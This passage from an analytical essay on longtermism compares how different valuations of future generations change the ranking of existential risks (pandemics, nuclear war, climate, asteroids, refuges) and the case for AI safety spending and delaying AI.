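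Floris believes these rights are weaker than those of people alive today. He argues that being an expected person matters only because being an actual person does, and that the source of a value is worth more than what derives its value from it. So if the same money could either prevent the worst effects of climate change or feed people who are starving now, and the interests are equally weighty, we should feed the starving. But a future person's vital interests can outweigh a present person's minor ones. Floris concludes that protecting the future should be *a* key moral priority but not *the* key priority, which matches MacAskill's distinction between longtermism and strong longtermism.

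The step from "derived" to "weaker" is doubtful. Floris accepts that a person born in the year 4000 will be as much a person as anyone alive today. They are merely "expected" now because they might never exist, and we can allow for this by weighting their claims by the probability that they will. It isn't obvious why we should then reduce those claims again. Floris also says nothing about numbers when he compares equally weighty interests, though strong longtermists rely on numbers above all. They could accept that one present person's right outweighs one future person's and still give priority to a trillion future people.

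His argument also applies better to a ruined future than to extinction. His examples include rights to a sustainable environment and enough material resources, but if humanity dies out, nobody will exist to lack either. Extinction would violate future people's rights only if they had a right to be born, which few people accept. A rights-based view therefore gives strong reasons to avoid leaving our descendants under a permanent dictatorship, but its case against extinction rests mainly on the rights of the people the catastrophe would kill.

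### Humanity as something worth preserving

Alexander told Lifland that his longtermism came down to a feeling that human extinction "would be extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". The philosopher Johann Frick defended a version of this view in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). He contrasted two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that more happy people would live. The other, which he found more attractive, is that humanity is valuable in itself and the right response to something valuable is to preserve it. Someone who loves a language wants it to survive, but does not necessarily want it to have as many speakers as possible.

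On this view, the loss from extinction is roughly the same however many people might have lived. The view therefore avoids the astronomical figures and is compatible with a small population. The view also explains why a war that kills everyone is so much worse than one that kills 99.9% of people.

It is hard to say how large the fixed amount is. For F to reach 1, humanity's survival has to be worth eight billion lives, in addition to the lives the catastrophe would take. A project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 8,000 lives, before counting the present people it might save. People make some sacrifices to preserve languages and species, but they would rarely let thousands of people die to save one. Humanity may well be worth far more to us than any language, but Frick's argument doesn't show how much it is worth, or whether a humanity that lasts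 a million years is much better than one that lasts ten thousand.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked his readers to imagine that everyone now alive lives out a normal life but no more children are born. He argued that much of what we do, from cancer research to writing novels, would then seem pointless to many of us, even though nobody would die early. If he is right, even people who care only about the present generation have a reason to want there to be a future one. But this applies only if people can see the end coming, so it adds little to the badness of a sudden catastrophe.

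Ord lists five possible foundations for concern about existential risk in *The Precipice* (2020), which *Ethics of existential risk* summarizes as the future, the present, the past, civilizational virtues and cosmic significance. For the past, he draws on Edmund Burke, who in 1790 described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Our ancestors built up knowledge and institutions over many generations, and if we let humanity end, we would destroy what they left us and fail to pass it on. The appeal to virtue treats humanity as a single person who is careless about deadly dangers and has too little patience and prudence. Cosmic significance depends on whether there is intelligent life elsewhere. If there isn't, our extinction would leave a universe in which nothing can understand or appreciate anything.

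These appeals can persuade people who distrust calculations about trillions of lives, including conservatives, whom the rest of the debate mostly ignores. But humanity is not a person with a character, and the dead may have no interests left to protect. Even if the appeals succeed, they show only that recklessness is bad. A country can stop being reckless long before it makes existential risk its top priority, so the appeals are a better argument for doing more about the risk than for putting it first.

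### Acting without knowing which view is right

Nobody can be certain which of these views is correct. One common proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, and weight the value each option has under each view by the probability that the view is true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99% chance that future lives don't count and a 1% chance that they count in full. With 10<sup>14</sup> future people, F is 12,500 on the second view, so its expected value is 125. That is enough to put reducing existential risk above bednets, Lifland's animal charities and even the hens. A credence of one in 12,500 would be enough to beat bednets alone.

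Critics object to how little concern for future people is enough to favor reducing existential risk. In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, the philosopher Elizabeth Hupfer cites estimates by Greaves and MacAskill that $100 saves 0.025 lives if spent on bednets but adds a trillion future lives if spent on preventing an AI takeover. With those numbers, a credence of one in 40 trillion would be enough to choose AI. Hupfer's own objection is that if everyone always puts the future first, money gradually moves away from those who need it most, even though no single donation to the future harms the poor. A longtermist could adopt a rule against causing serious harm to present people. But Hupfer argues that an absolute rule would undermine longtermism, while a rule that high enough stakes can override would always give way to trillions of future lives.

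The calculation also assumes that different moral views measure value in the same units. Contractualists don't think there is a total to maximize, so it isn't clear what number to enter for their view. Large stakes can also count against reducing existential risk. A person with a 1% credence that the future will be good and counts in full may also have a 1% credence in a view on which suffering makes it equally bad, and the two cancel out.

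People who want to give the big numbers less influence can follow the view they think most likely, but then someone who is 51% confident in presentism ignores future people completely. Another option is a moral parliament, in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credibility and they bargain over what to do. A view with 20% of the delegates might get about a fifth of the budget, however high the stakes are on that view. Lewis points out that existential-risk work does well in this parliament, because person-affecting delegates think it is a good use of money, even if not the best. They would give it up only for something better, whereas they might fight hard against a project they considered worthless.

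The objection to large stakes also matters much less when existential risk reduction is compared with bednets than when it is compared with animal welfare. Someone who is 63% confident in a 1% discount rate, and otherwise a presentist, has an expected F of about 1, which is enough to match bednets at Thornley's price without any astronomical numbers. Matching animal welfare at $450 takes an F of 19, which a 1% discount rate can't supply at any level of confidence. Reaching 19 requires giving real weight to people many centuries away, and the critics' worries about relying on astronomical numbers then apply in full.

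## How does longtermism rank pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes?

Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. If only present lives count, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. If the future is worth a thousand times as much as the present generation, the second step is about a thousand times as bad as the first.

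This assumes that the survivors of the first war rebuild. Suppose there is a probability *q* that they never do, and let F again be the value of the whole future, measured in present generations. The first step then costs 0.99 + *q*F and the second costs 0.01 + (1 − *q*)F, so the second is larger only when

(1 − 2*q*)F > 0.98

If recovery is certain, even someone who values the entire future no more than the people now alive (an F of about 1) should agree with Parfit. If the survivors have an even chance of recovering or worse, no value of F supports his view, because the first war already destroys at least half of the expected future. A longtermist's ranking of catastrophes therefore depends heavily on what would happen after a global collapse, which nobody has ever observed.

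### Do most people agree with Parfit?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of the comparison to the public. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified "catastrophe" and lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. They randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question. Those who ranked the outcomes from no deaths as best to extinction as worst then said which of the two differences was greater. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows how many chose the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying.

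| Version of the question | British | American |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a very long and much happier future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues think that participants who read the plain version focus on the victims and overlook what comes later. The results for zebras and sterilization support this explanation, since both versions make the immediate suffering less vivid, though the American result for sterilization was not statistically significant.

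The answers don't show how much people value the future. If recovery is certain, going from 80% dead to extinction is a greater loss than going from no deaths to 80% dead whenever F, the value of the future relative to the lives of everyone now alive, exceeds 0.6. Three-quarters of the British participants given the plain version judged the loss of the first 80% to be greater, but some may have doubted that the survivors would recover. The reminder said that humanity could recover and have a long future, so it may have changed that belief as well as drawing attention to the future.

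Of the 28 people who named existential risk as their most important cause, 24 chose the second difference without prompting. The sample is tiny, and it can't show whether this judgment led them to the work or came from it.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that Americans rank preventing extinction sixth out of eight priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another of their surveys, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be the top priority.

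They then tried to lower that threshold. They first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be to deserve top priority. This cut the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But neither this question nor a short course in multiplying probabilities by stakes made participants more willing to put extinction ahead of healthcare or education. Calculations like the ones below may therefore do little to change what voters want.

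### Three risks in one sum

Ord's estimates from 2020 are one person's guesses, but they can illustrate how counting the future changes a ranking of catastrophes. This example assumes that a full-scale nuclear war kills five billion people and an existential catastrophe kills all eight billion.

| Risk this century | Chance | Expected present deaths | Chance that humanity loses its future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
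| Full-scale nuclear war | 5% | 250 million | 0.1% |
| Existential engineered pandemic | 3% | 240 million | 3% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | 10% | 800 million | 10% |

If only present lives count, the expected losses from nuclear war and pandemics are about equal, and the expected loss from AI is roughly three times as large as either. If the future is worth a thousand present generations, or eight trillion lives, the expected loss becomes about 8 billion lives for nuclear war, 240 billion for pandemics and 800 billion for AI, a ratio of roughly 1 to 30 to 100.

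Most of the change happens at much lower values of F:

| Value of the future (F) | Pandemics relative to nuclear war | AI relative to nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 27 |
| 100 | 23 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 97 |

Someone who thinks the future matters ten times as much as the present is far from being a strong longtermist, but already has reason to worry eight times as much about pandemics as about nuclear war.

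The chance of recovery is the input that matters most. Ord's two figures for nuclear war, 5% and 0.1%, imply that humanity would never recover from 2% of full-scale wars. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, assume that 10% of biological attacks that kill more than five billion people would end in extinction. If we apply their 10% to nuclear war, the ratio shrinks from 1 : 30 : 100 to about 1 : 6 : 20. So a fivefold increase in the chance of never recovering changes the relative importance of nuclear war about fivefold, while raising F from 100 to 1,000 changes it by only about a quarter. There is little evidence for either the 2% or the 10%.

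The ranking can also depend on how long recovery takes. As Shulman and Thornley explain, Ord doesn't call a catastrophe existential if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. A strong longtermist can treat such a delay as a small loss, but people with shorter horizons cannot. Suppose a nuclear war kills five of the world's eight billion people and keeps births down by the same proportion for 200 years. For someone who discounts future lives by 1% a year, the war destroys more than half the value of the future, and its expected loss is about the same as that of Ord's pandemic. Nuclear war therefore falls in the ranking mainly for people who care about the very distant future.

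The pandemic row is incomplete because it includes only pandemics that end humanity's future. In the 2008 conference survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median participant gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. With today's population, those answers imply at least 240 million expected deaths, the same as Ord's figure. A third of those deaths come from pandemics that humanity survives. Someone who counts only present lives should care a good deal about them, but they add almost nothing to the total if F is 1,000.

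The ratios also compare only the sizes of the problems, not how much spending would reduce them. If a dollar could remove a thirty times larger share of nuclear risk than of pandemic risk, a longtermist would be indifferent between funding the two, while a present-focused donor would strongly prefer the nuclear work.

### Which pandemics to prepare for

To get his figure of $104,167 per life for biological risk, Lifland combined Ord's 3% with a cost estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. They started from a World Bank estimate that bringing human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimal international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. They put the cost for a century at $250 billion. They assumed the program would also cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by a fifth, but the risk of extinction by only 1%, because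 anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a pathogen to defeat medicine.

They made three estimates of the extinction risk, one from the 2008 survey, one from accident rates in research on dangerous viruses, and one by extrapolating from past attacks and wars. In the record of terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If that pattern holds for the largest attacks, about one attack in 70,000 kills more than five billion people. Assuming one attack a year, and that a tenth of the attacks that large lead to extinction, the risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million per year.

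If 10<sup>16</sup> future years of life are counted, the program costs between 12 cents and $1,600 for each year of life it saves by preventing extinction. Against attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people, the figure is $250,000 to $2.5 million. Discounting the future at 1 to 5% a year raises the cost of preventing extinction to between $770 and $52,000 per year of life with the survey's risk estimate, and to between $110,000 and $16 million with the other two estimates.

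Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that even policymakers with short horizons do better to prepare for the worst case than for small attacks. The survey estimate supports this. But if preventing extinction costs $16 million per year of life, it costs at least six times as much as preventing attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people. That is still less than the cost of preventing attacks that kill ten people or fewer, which is at least $25 million per year of life.

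Their comparison also omits disasters between attacks that kill 100,000 people and extinction, such as a repeat of the 1918 flu, which killed more than 50 million. Suppose that one such pandemic would otherwise occur this century and that the program has a one-in-five chance of preventing it. The program would then save 10 million lives in expectation, at $25,000 each, or $500 per year of life if each victim would have lived another 50 years. That is lower than any of their discounted figures for extinction. A policymaker with a short horizon should therefore buy the program for its effect on ordinary pandemics, even though a longtermist should buy it to reduce the risk of extinction.

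They would disagree about what to add to it. The prototype vaccines in Shulman and Thornley's package would be very useful against something like COVID-19. But an attacker might choose a virus that the vaccines don't cover, or release several viruses at once that have long incubation periods and resist existing vaccines. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore give more weight to treatments that work against many pathogens and to tests that can detect an unknown one before anyone has symptoms.

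They also suggest cheap experiments in keeping society running. A government could pay power and sanitation workers to do their jobs for a year without catching flu. This would save few lives in an ordinary flu season, but it would show whether essential services could continue during a pandemic that killed almost everyone it infected.

Preventing biological weapons becomes more important too. In 2017 the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while its counterpart for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. A stronger convention would do little against natural pandemics, which are much less likely to kill everyone than a pathogen designed to do so.

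Some of the most expensive work serves both purposes. The wastewater network in Shulman and Thornley's package would look for genetic material that was becoming more common, so it could detect an engineered virus as well as a natural one. It would cost $18.4 billion to establish in the United States and $10.4 billion a year to run, about two-fifths of the package's pandemic budget. Good protective equipment also works against pathogens that nobody has identified.

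All of this assumes that a disease could kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that such a disease would have to reach isolated populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat every countermeasure, and that natural selection often makes the deadliest diseases spread less well. But they also cite the Western Abenaki, a Native American people whose population fell by 98% after contact with European diseases, and a species of rat on Christmas Island that disease wiped out. These cases show how lethal disease can be in one place, but not that it could reach everywhere. If even the worst pandemic left survivors who could rebuild, longtermists would lose most of their reason for ranking pandemics above nuclear war.

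Governments have done little by the standards of either view. In their 2025 chapter, Shulman and Thornley report that American spending on preventing pandemics has not grown much since 2019, despite COVID-19. The PREVENT Pandemics Act added only about $2 billion, and Congress dropped a proposed $2.7 billion when it turned the Build Back Better bill into the Inflation Reduction Act. They add that much of the existing spending is poorly suited to the most extreme threats.

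### When counting the future reverses the answer

Longtermism can also make a project that otherwise seems good count as harmful. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether a philanthropist should try to speed up science. Faster science makes people richer and healthier sooner, but it also brings forward what Clancy calls the "time of perils", when many more people can engineer deadly viruses. He takes his estimates of the danger from the superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

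If we ignore extinction, the benefits of science easily outweigh the new dangers. The dangers would have to kill more than about 0.13% of people every year to exceed the benefits. The specialists' forecasts imply that 0.0385% would die per year, and the superforecasters' forecasts imply 0.0021%.

If extinction is included, the answer depends on the value of the future beyond the dangerous period. Under the specialists' forecasts, faster science does more harm than good if that future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare. The superforecasters think extinction is about 140 times less likely, so the threshold under their forecasts is 20,000 to 100,000 years. The average person alive has perhaps 35 years left, so these thresholds correspond to an F of roughly 3 to 14 for the specialists and 570 to 2,900 for the superforecasters.

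People with an F of 1 should therefore want faster science whichever group they believe, and people with an F of 10,000 should oppose it. For people with an F of 100, the answer depends on which group they believe. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters, but he calculates that on the specialists' forecasts, someone with a discount rate below 1.4% would prefer to pause science. The lowest rate in the US government's 2023 guidance was 1.1%, so a budget official using that rate could reach the same conclusion without being a longtermist.

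Science may also help to end the danger. Clancy points out that research funding rose quickly in response to AIDS, and that COVID-19 produced even more clinical trials than its potential death toll would predict. But if faster science brings the danger forward by a year, it has to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2% to compensate. Clancy estimates that a year of science typically cuts ordinary mortality by about 0.26%. His model therefore gives longtermists reason to support vaccines and early warning systems in particular, but to be more cautious about speeding up biology in general.

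### Nuclear war

Nuclear war drops further in the ranking than any other major risk when we count the distant future. Shulman and Thornley expect that a strong longtermist government with a fixed budget for catastrophes would move some money from nuclear projects to AI and pandemic projects, even ones that fail a cost-benefit test. They think this would barely reduce existential risk, because a government that followed cost-benefit analysis would already have funded the best AI and pandemic projects. That reasoning applies less to a private donor, who can't assume that the best projects already have funding.

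Nuclear war may threaten the long-run future in other ways. Ord calls an event that makes later existential catastrophes more likely a risk factor. Suppose that a full-scale war raised the chance of a later existential catastrophe by ten percentage points, because the survivors were poorer, more hostile to one another and less careful with dangerous technology. If the chance of such a war is 5% per century, it would add half a percentage point of existential risk indirectly, five times Ord's direct estimate. Pandemics would still rank higher, but by a factor of about five instead of 30. Shulman and Thornley also mention that a war might change the character of the societies that shape the future. A lasting change for the worse could matter a great deal to a longtermist, even if it was too subtle to count as a collapse.

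The present-focused case depends more on the climate after a war. The estimate of five billion deaths assumes that smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and destroys harvests for years. Some scientists doubt the effect would be so severe, and Shulman's lower death estimate rests partly on a similar doubt. If they are right, a present-focused person should also rank nuclear war lower.

Preventing nuclear war is good whether or not longtermism is true. Longtermism gives extra weight to measures that help survivors rebuild, such as ways to produce food without much sunlight. But these measures could also save billions of people alive today from starving, so longtermists have little reason to sacrifice prevention for recovery work, or recovery work for prevention.

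### Climate change

Climate change moves up the ranking when concern for the future extends a few centuries, then down when it extends much further. Someone who counts only people now alive should rank it low, since much of the harm from today's emissions will fall on people not yet born. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone living in the next two centuries should rank it much higher. But a strong longtermist would rank it below the risks more likely to cause extinction, because warming is unlikely to kill everyone.

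Critics find this ranking perverse. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) accepts that runaway warming is unlikely but argues that even ordinary warming will bring famines, mass migration, political instability and war. Torres's *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (2022) objects that longtermism rests on controversial ethical ideas, including the claim that the universe is better with more happy people in it.

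Longtermists don't claim that climate change is harmless. A reader's comment under Torres's article quotes 80,000 Hours as warning that it could destabilize society and worsen the threats from engineered pandemics, AI and nuclear war. The comment also quotes the researcher John Halstead, who calls climate change one of the world's most important problems but thinks those three are "more pressing on the margin because they are so neglected". His argument is that a problem many people already work on offers fewer easy opportunities, which is just as true if we count only present lives.

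The critics have a stronger point about extreme warming. MacAskill wrote that even 15 degrees of warming would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions. Torres asked the climate scientist Timothy Lenton, who called this "complete nonsense". The reader who defended longtermists against Torres agreed on this point, because crops die at around 45°C but lose nearly all their yield at 30 to 34°C during flowering. Warming of 15 degrees is a very extreme scenario, but the existential risk from climate change lies mostly in extreme scenarios, so a mistake about farming at such temperatures could make longtermists underestimate that risk.

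Their other argument is that one disaster could lead to others. Shulman and Thornley agree that climate change is a risk factor, since it could worsen conflicts between countries, push them toward risky technological fixes and leave them less able to survive other disasters. Even a weak effect could be important. Ord's estimates for AI and pandemics add up to about 13%. If climate change raised that total by a hundredth, it would add 0.13 percentage points, more than his estimate of the direct risk from nuclear war.

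Nobody has shown that the effect is that large or ruled out that it is ten times larger. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* notes that most economic models still treat each danger separately. It cites *Climate Endgame* (2022), in which Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that economists have neglected catastrophic warming and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't deal with it.

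A longtermist can accept that warming threatens humanity through a chain of events and still prefer to intervene at a different point in the chain. For example, if warming makes a biological war more likely, better protection against engineered pathogens reduces the danger from that war whatever its cause. The critics' argument is most persuasive when one measure makes many of these chains less likely, as a faster move away from fossil fuels might, and when we don't know which chain is the most dangerous.

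### Asteroids, volcanoes and physics experiments

Asteroids pose almost no danger compared with pandemics. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* gives estimates of up to about one in 100 million per year for an impact that causes extinction. That is one in a million per century, or 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today, compared with 240 million from the pandemic risk Ord estimates. Counting future generations multiplies both figures equally, because both catastrophes would kill everyone. It makes asteroids about thirty times more important relative to nuclear war, but still roughly a thousand times less important than nuclear war.

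Asteroid defence might still deserve money because it is cheap. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite an estimate that a $1 billion deflection system would save a year of life for about $2.50 when future generations count. If such a system halved the risk of extinction from asteroids for a century, it would save 4,000 present lives in expectation, at $250,000 each. The US government pays more than that to prevent a death, so present lives might justify the system for a group of governments that shared the cost, but not for a donor who could buy bednets. If F is 1,000, the cost falls to $250 per life, and even that donor should be interested.

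Volcanoes are harder to rank. The same paper cites an upper limit of about one in a billion per year for all natural extinction risks together, based partly on how late the Earth formed. This argument works best for events that would destroy a whole planet, and is little help in estimating the risk of an eruption that starved humanity but left other life intact. The limit is also below some estimates for asteroids alone, so the paper treats it as a rough guide. A giant eruption would do much of its damage as a nuclear winter would, by darkening the sky and ruining harvests. Some people would probably survive, so eruptions should rank lower when we count the distant future, for much the same reason that nuclear war does. Nobody knows how to stop an eruption, so the remaining options are to arrange emergency food and prepare for recovery.

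Around 2000, some people worried that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists reassured the public that the chance was below one in 50 million, and had theoretical reasons to think the true risk was far lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that with six billion people alive, this bound still allowed for 120 expected deaths. Using regulators' standards for radiation, he calculated that the acceptable risk was about one in a million billion per year, even if future generations counted for nothing. The reassurance could therefore be shown to be inadequate without appealing to longtermism. Counting future generations could lower the acceptable risk by many orders of magnitude.

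### Refuges

Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for things that do little for present people but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge, a large, well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilization.

Almost all the value of a refuge against pandemics could come from protecting future generations. Suppose a refuge costs $10 billion and holds 10,000 people. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance this century of a pandemic that would kill everyone outside, and that the refuge would then have a 50% chance of saving humanity. It would save 50 present lives in expectation, at $200 million each, which no government would pay. But it would also lower the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. If the future is worth only as much as the present generation, that is equivalent to saving 40 million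 lives, at $250 each.

This modest value of the future isn't enough to justify a refuge if it comes from discounting. If the 10,000 survivors' numbers grew by 2% a year, the population would take almost 700 years to return to eight billion. At a discount rate of 1%, a person born then counts for about a thousandth as much as a person today. At the same rate, F is 1.6 if humanity avoids the catastrophe, but the refuge would preserve less than 1% of that value. Someone who mainly cares about the next few generations therefore has good reason to support most protection against pandemics but little reason to build a refuge, which mainly benefits people many centuries away.

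The estimate also depends heavily on whether the refuge would work. The occupants would have to get inside before the pathogen reached them, stay long enough, and then rebuild. If the chance of success is one in 200 instead of one in two, the cost per life rises a hundredfold, to $25,000 when F is 1 and $25 when F is 1,000. A strong longtermist can therefore justify refuges even if the estimate contains large errors, which is one reason critics distrust this way of reasoning.

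Shulman and Thornley would let citizens' willingness to pay decide how many refuges to build, and they are optimistic that people can be persuaded. They cite the experiment in which a reminder about the long-term consequences roughly doubled the number who found extinction uniquely bad. But Coleman and colleagues found that people could lower the risk level at which they said preventing extinction should come first without changing how they ranked it against other priorities. Participants can agree with Parfit without spending any money, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would pay for a refuge.

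### How a funder might choose

*Talking about longtermism isn't very important* reports that Nadeau's remark was about how Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ranks existential risks against lesser catastrophes. One commenter on the post expects far more deaths from events that kill between 10% and 99% of humanity than from events that kill more than 99%. If that is right, a funder who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible among people alive today should spend mainly on preventing catastrophes that leave survivors.

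The fund that Linch proposed would instead pay for each 0.01 percentage point of existential risk removed. It would give no direct credit for preventing a pandemic that would kill two billion people but leave the rest able to recover. To be paid for that work, applicants would have to show that the pandemic would make extinction or permanent collapse more likely. This would keep the goal clear, but it would give them an incentive to exaggerate how fragile civilization is.

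A funder can also calculate the value of F at which its choice between two projects would change. Suppose $100 million could lower the chance of a full-scale nuclear war by 0.01 percentage points, or the chance of an extinction-level pandemic by 0.002 points. In expectation, the nuclear project would save 500,000 present lives and the pandemic project 160,000. Using Ord's implied 2% chance that humanity never recovers from such a war, the pandemic project is better if F exceeds 2.4. Using Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 10%, the threshold rises to 4.3.

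These thresholds are low by longtermist standards, but a 1% discount rate, which gives an F of 1.6, does not reach either of them. Two program officers could thus agree about every probability, both care about future generations, and still fund different projects. They could also agree about future generations and disagree because one of them expects survivors to rebuild more easily. Clancy's report, which he wrote as a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, is useful here because it gives the value of the future at which the recommendation changes, so readers who disagree with him about that value can still use his results. (It represents his own views and not the foundation's.)

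Another commenter under *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* expects the choice to become harder. Once governments and other institutions take up the cheap work that almost everyone wants, perhaps over the next few decades, longtermist funders will have to concentrate on projects that only they have reason to support, such as refuges.

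## How does the answer change the case for AI safety?

People who argue that existential risk matters even without longtermism usually have AI in mind. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is about three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, and many forecasters expect the danger to come within the lifetimes of most people now alive. But if safe advanced AI would cure diseases and stop aging, delaying it means that more of these people die before it arrives. Someone who counts only present people therefore has a reason to hurry that matters much less to a longtermist. They can both support spending money on AI safety and still disagree sharply about how fast to build AI.

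Forecasts of the risk from AI made in 2026 differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 2% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while Anthropic's head of alignment science gave a more than 10% chance that everyone would die within a decade. Expectations about dates vary too. Häggström reports in *Full speed ahead!* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" perhaps by late 2026, or perhaps a few years later. Ord told Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that people consistently make big mistakes about such dates, and listed 14 such mistakes.

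If AI arrives early, more of today's population will be in danger. On the simple age model used in the bednet comparison, about 89% of people alive in 2026 will still be alive in 2035, and 70% in 2050. But the same people would also be there to benefit if the AI turned out to be safe.

### How much to spend

The two views conflict least over funding safety research, because it need not slow AI down. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the fact that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

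Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a 0.3% mortality risk from COVID-19. At that rate, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 0.7% a year for twenty years, which is less than his estimate based on the value of life. COVID-19 mostly killed old people, though, so Americans might pay more to avoid a danger that threatened everyone equally.

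Jones's model covers two kinds of catastrophe. In one, someone misuses AI, for example by having a future chatbot design a lethal virus that causes no symptoms for three weeks. In the other, AI itself wipes out humanity, as a superintelligent alien might, perhaps without malice (Gilson 2026). In most of the scenarios he considers, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing.

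In *Preventing the terminator scenario*, Klement reports that the best level of spending is 8.3% of GDP if the risk is half of Jones's main assumption, and 5.9% if the money removes a fifth of the risk instead of half. Valuing children and grandchildren as well raises the best level to 29.5%.

One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year. The world spent less than $100 million on reducing catastrophic risk from AI in 2020, so a government could ignore future generations and still have reason to spend far more. Longtermism raises the maximum worth spending, but no government is near even the maximum justified without it. As in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the uncertain part is how much the spending would reduce the risk. Nobody has shown that $300 billion a year would remove half of it, or even a fifth.

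Believing in the danger might also make people less willing to pay to reduce it. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it, because people who may die soon have less reason to give anything up for a later benefit. For a purely selfish person, the yearly discount rate is the chance of dying from ordinary causes plus the chance of extinction. Parents can partly hedge against their own deaths, because their children will outlive them, but they can't hedge against extinction.

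Their conclusion holds for measures that remove a fixed amount of risk, but not for measures that remove a fixed share of it. For a selfish person with a 1% chance each year of dying from ordinary causes, halving a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% adds about four years of life expectancy, while halving a risk of 2% adds about 17. So people who become more worried about AI can still have more reason to pay for safety work, provided it cuts a large risk by roughly the same proportion as a small one.

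### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the eight billion alive. Suppose that safe AI would have prevented those deaths, and that unsafe AI would kill everyone. Counting only present lives, a year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. (Slightly less is enough, because the people who die during the delay would have gained nothing if the AI had been unsafe.)

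If the risk is 10%, a year's delay has to remove about a thirteenth of it to be justified, which seems possible if researchers use the time well. If the risk is 2%, the delay has to remove more than a third. If the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of humanity, a 2% risk amounts to 16 million expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide in three months, so even removing the whole risk would not justify a year's delay.

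The 0.75-point figure assumes that AI could prevent nearly every death. If it could prevent only a third of them, a quarter of a point would be enough. A slow rollout of the cures matters less than one might expect, because a year's delay would also push the rollout back by a year. The calculation also counts a 90-year-old's death the same as a child's. Many people would object that a 90-year-old has few years left, but that would no longer be true if AI could make old people young again.

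Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" argues that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by only about one part in a billion, 7.5 million times less than on the present-focused calculation. This is because a year's delay loses hardly any of a future lasting billions of years, while extinction loses all of it.

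This rate depends on assuming that future lives count as much as present ones, that they aren't discounted for coming later, and that a humanity that survives will settle the stars and last for an immense time. People with person-affecting views reject the first assumption, and Thorstad challenges the last with his argument about continuing risk. The rate also depends on assuming that humanity is safe while it waits. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, drops that assumption and weighs the danger of launching AI against the other dangers that continue until someone launches it. A longtermist should then launch AI once another year of waiting would raise the chance of some other existential catastrophe by more than it would raise the chance of a safe launch.

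Ord's estimate of a 3% risk from engineered pandemics is about 0.03% a year. The table shows how much a year's delay must reduce the risk from AI, with and without the pandemic risk. F is again the value of all later lives, measured in present generations. The last column assumes that safe AI would end the danger from pandemics.

| Value of the future (F) | Reduction needed if waiting is otherwise safe | Reduction needed with the pandemic risk |
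| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75pp | 0.78pp |
| 1 | 0.38pp | 0.41pp |
| 10 | 0.07pp | 0.10pp |
| 100 | 0.007pp | 0.04pp |
| 1,000 | 0.0007pp | 0.03pp |

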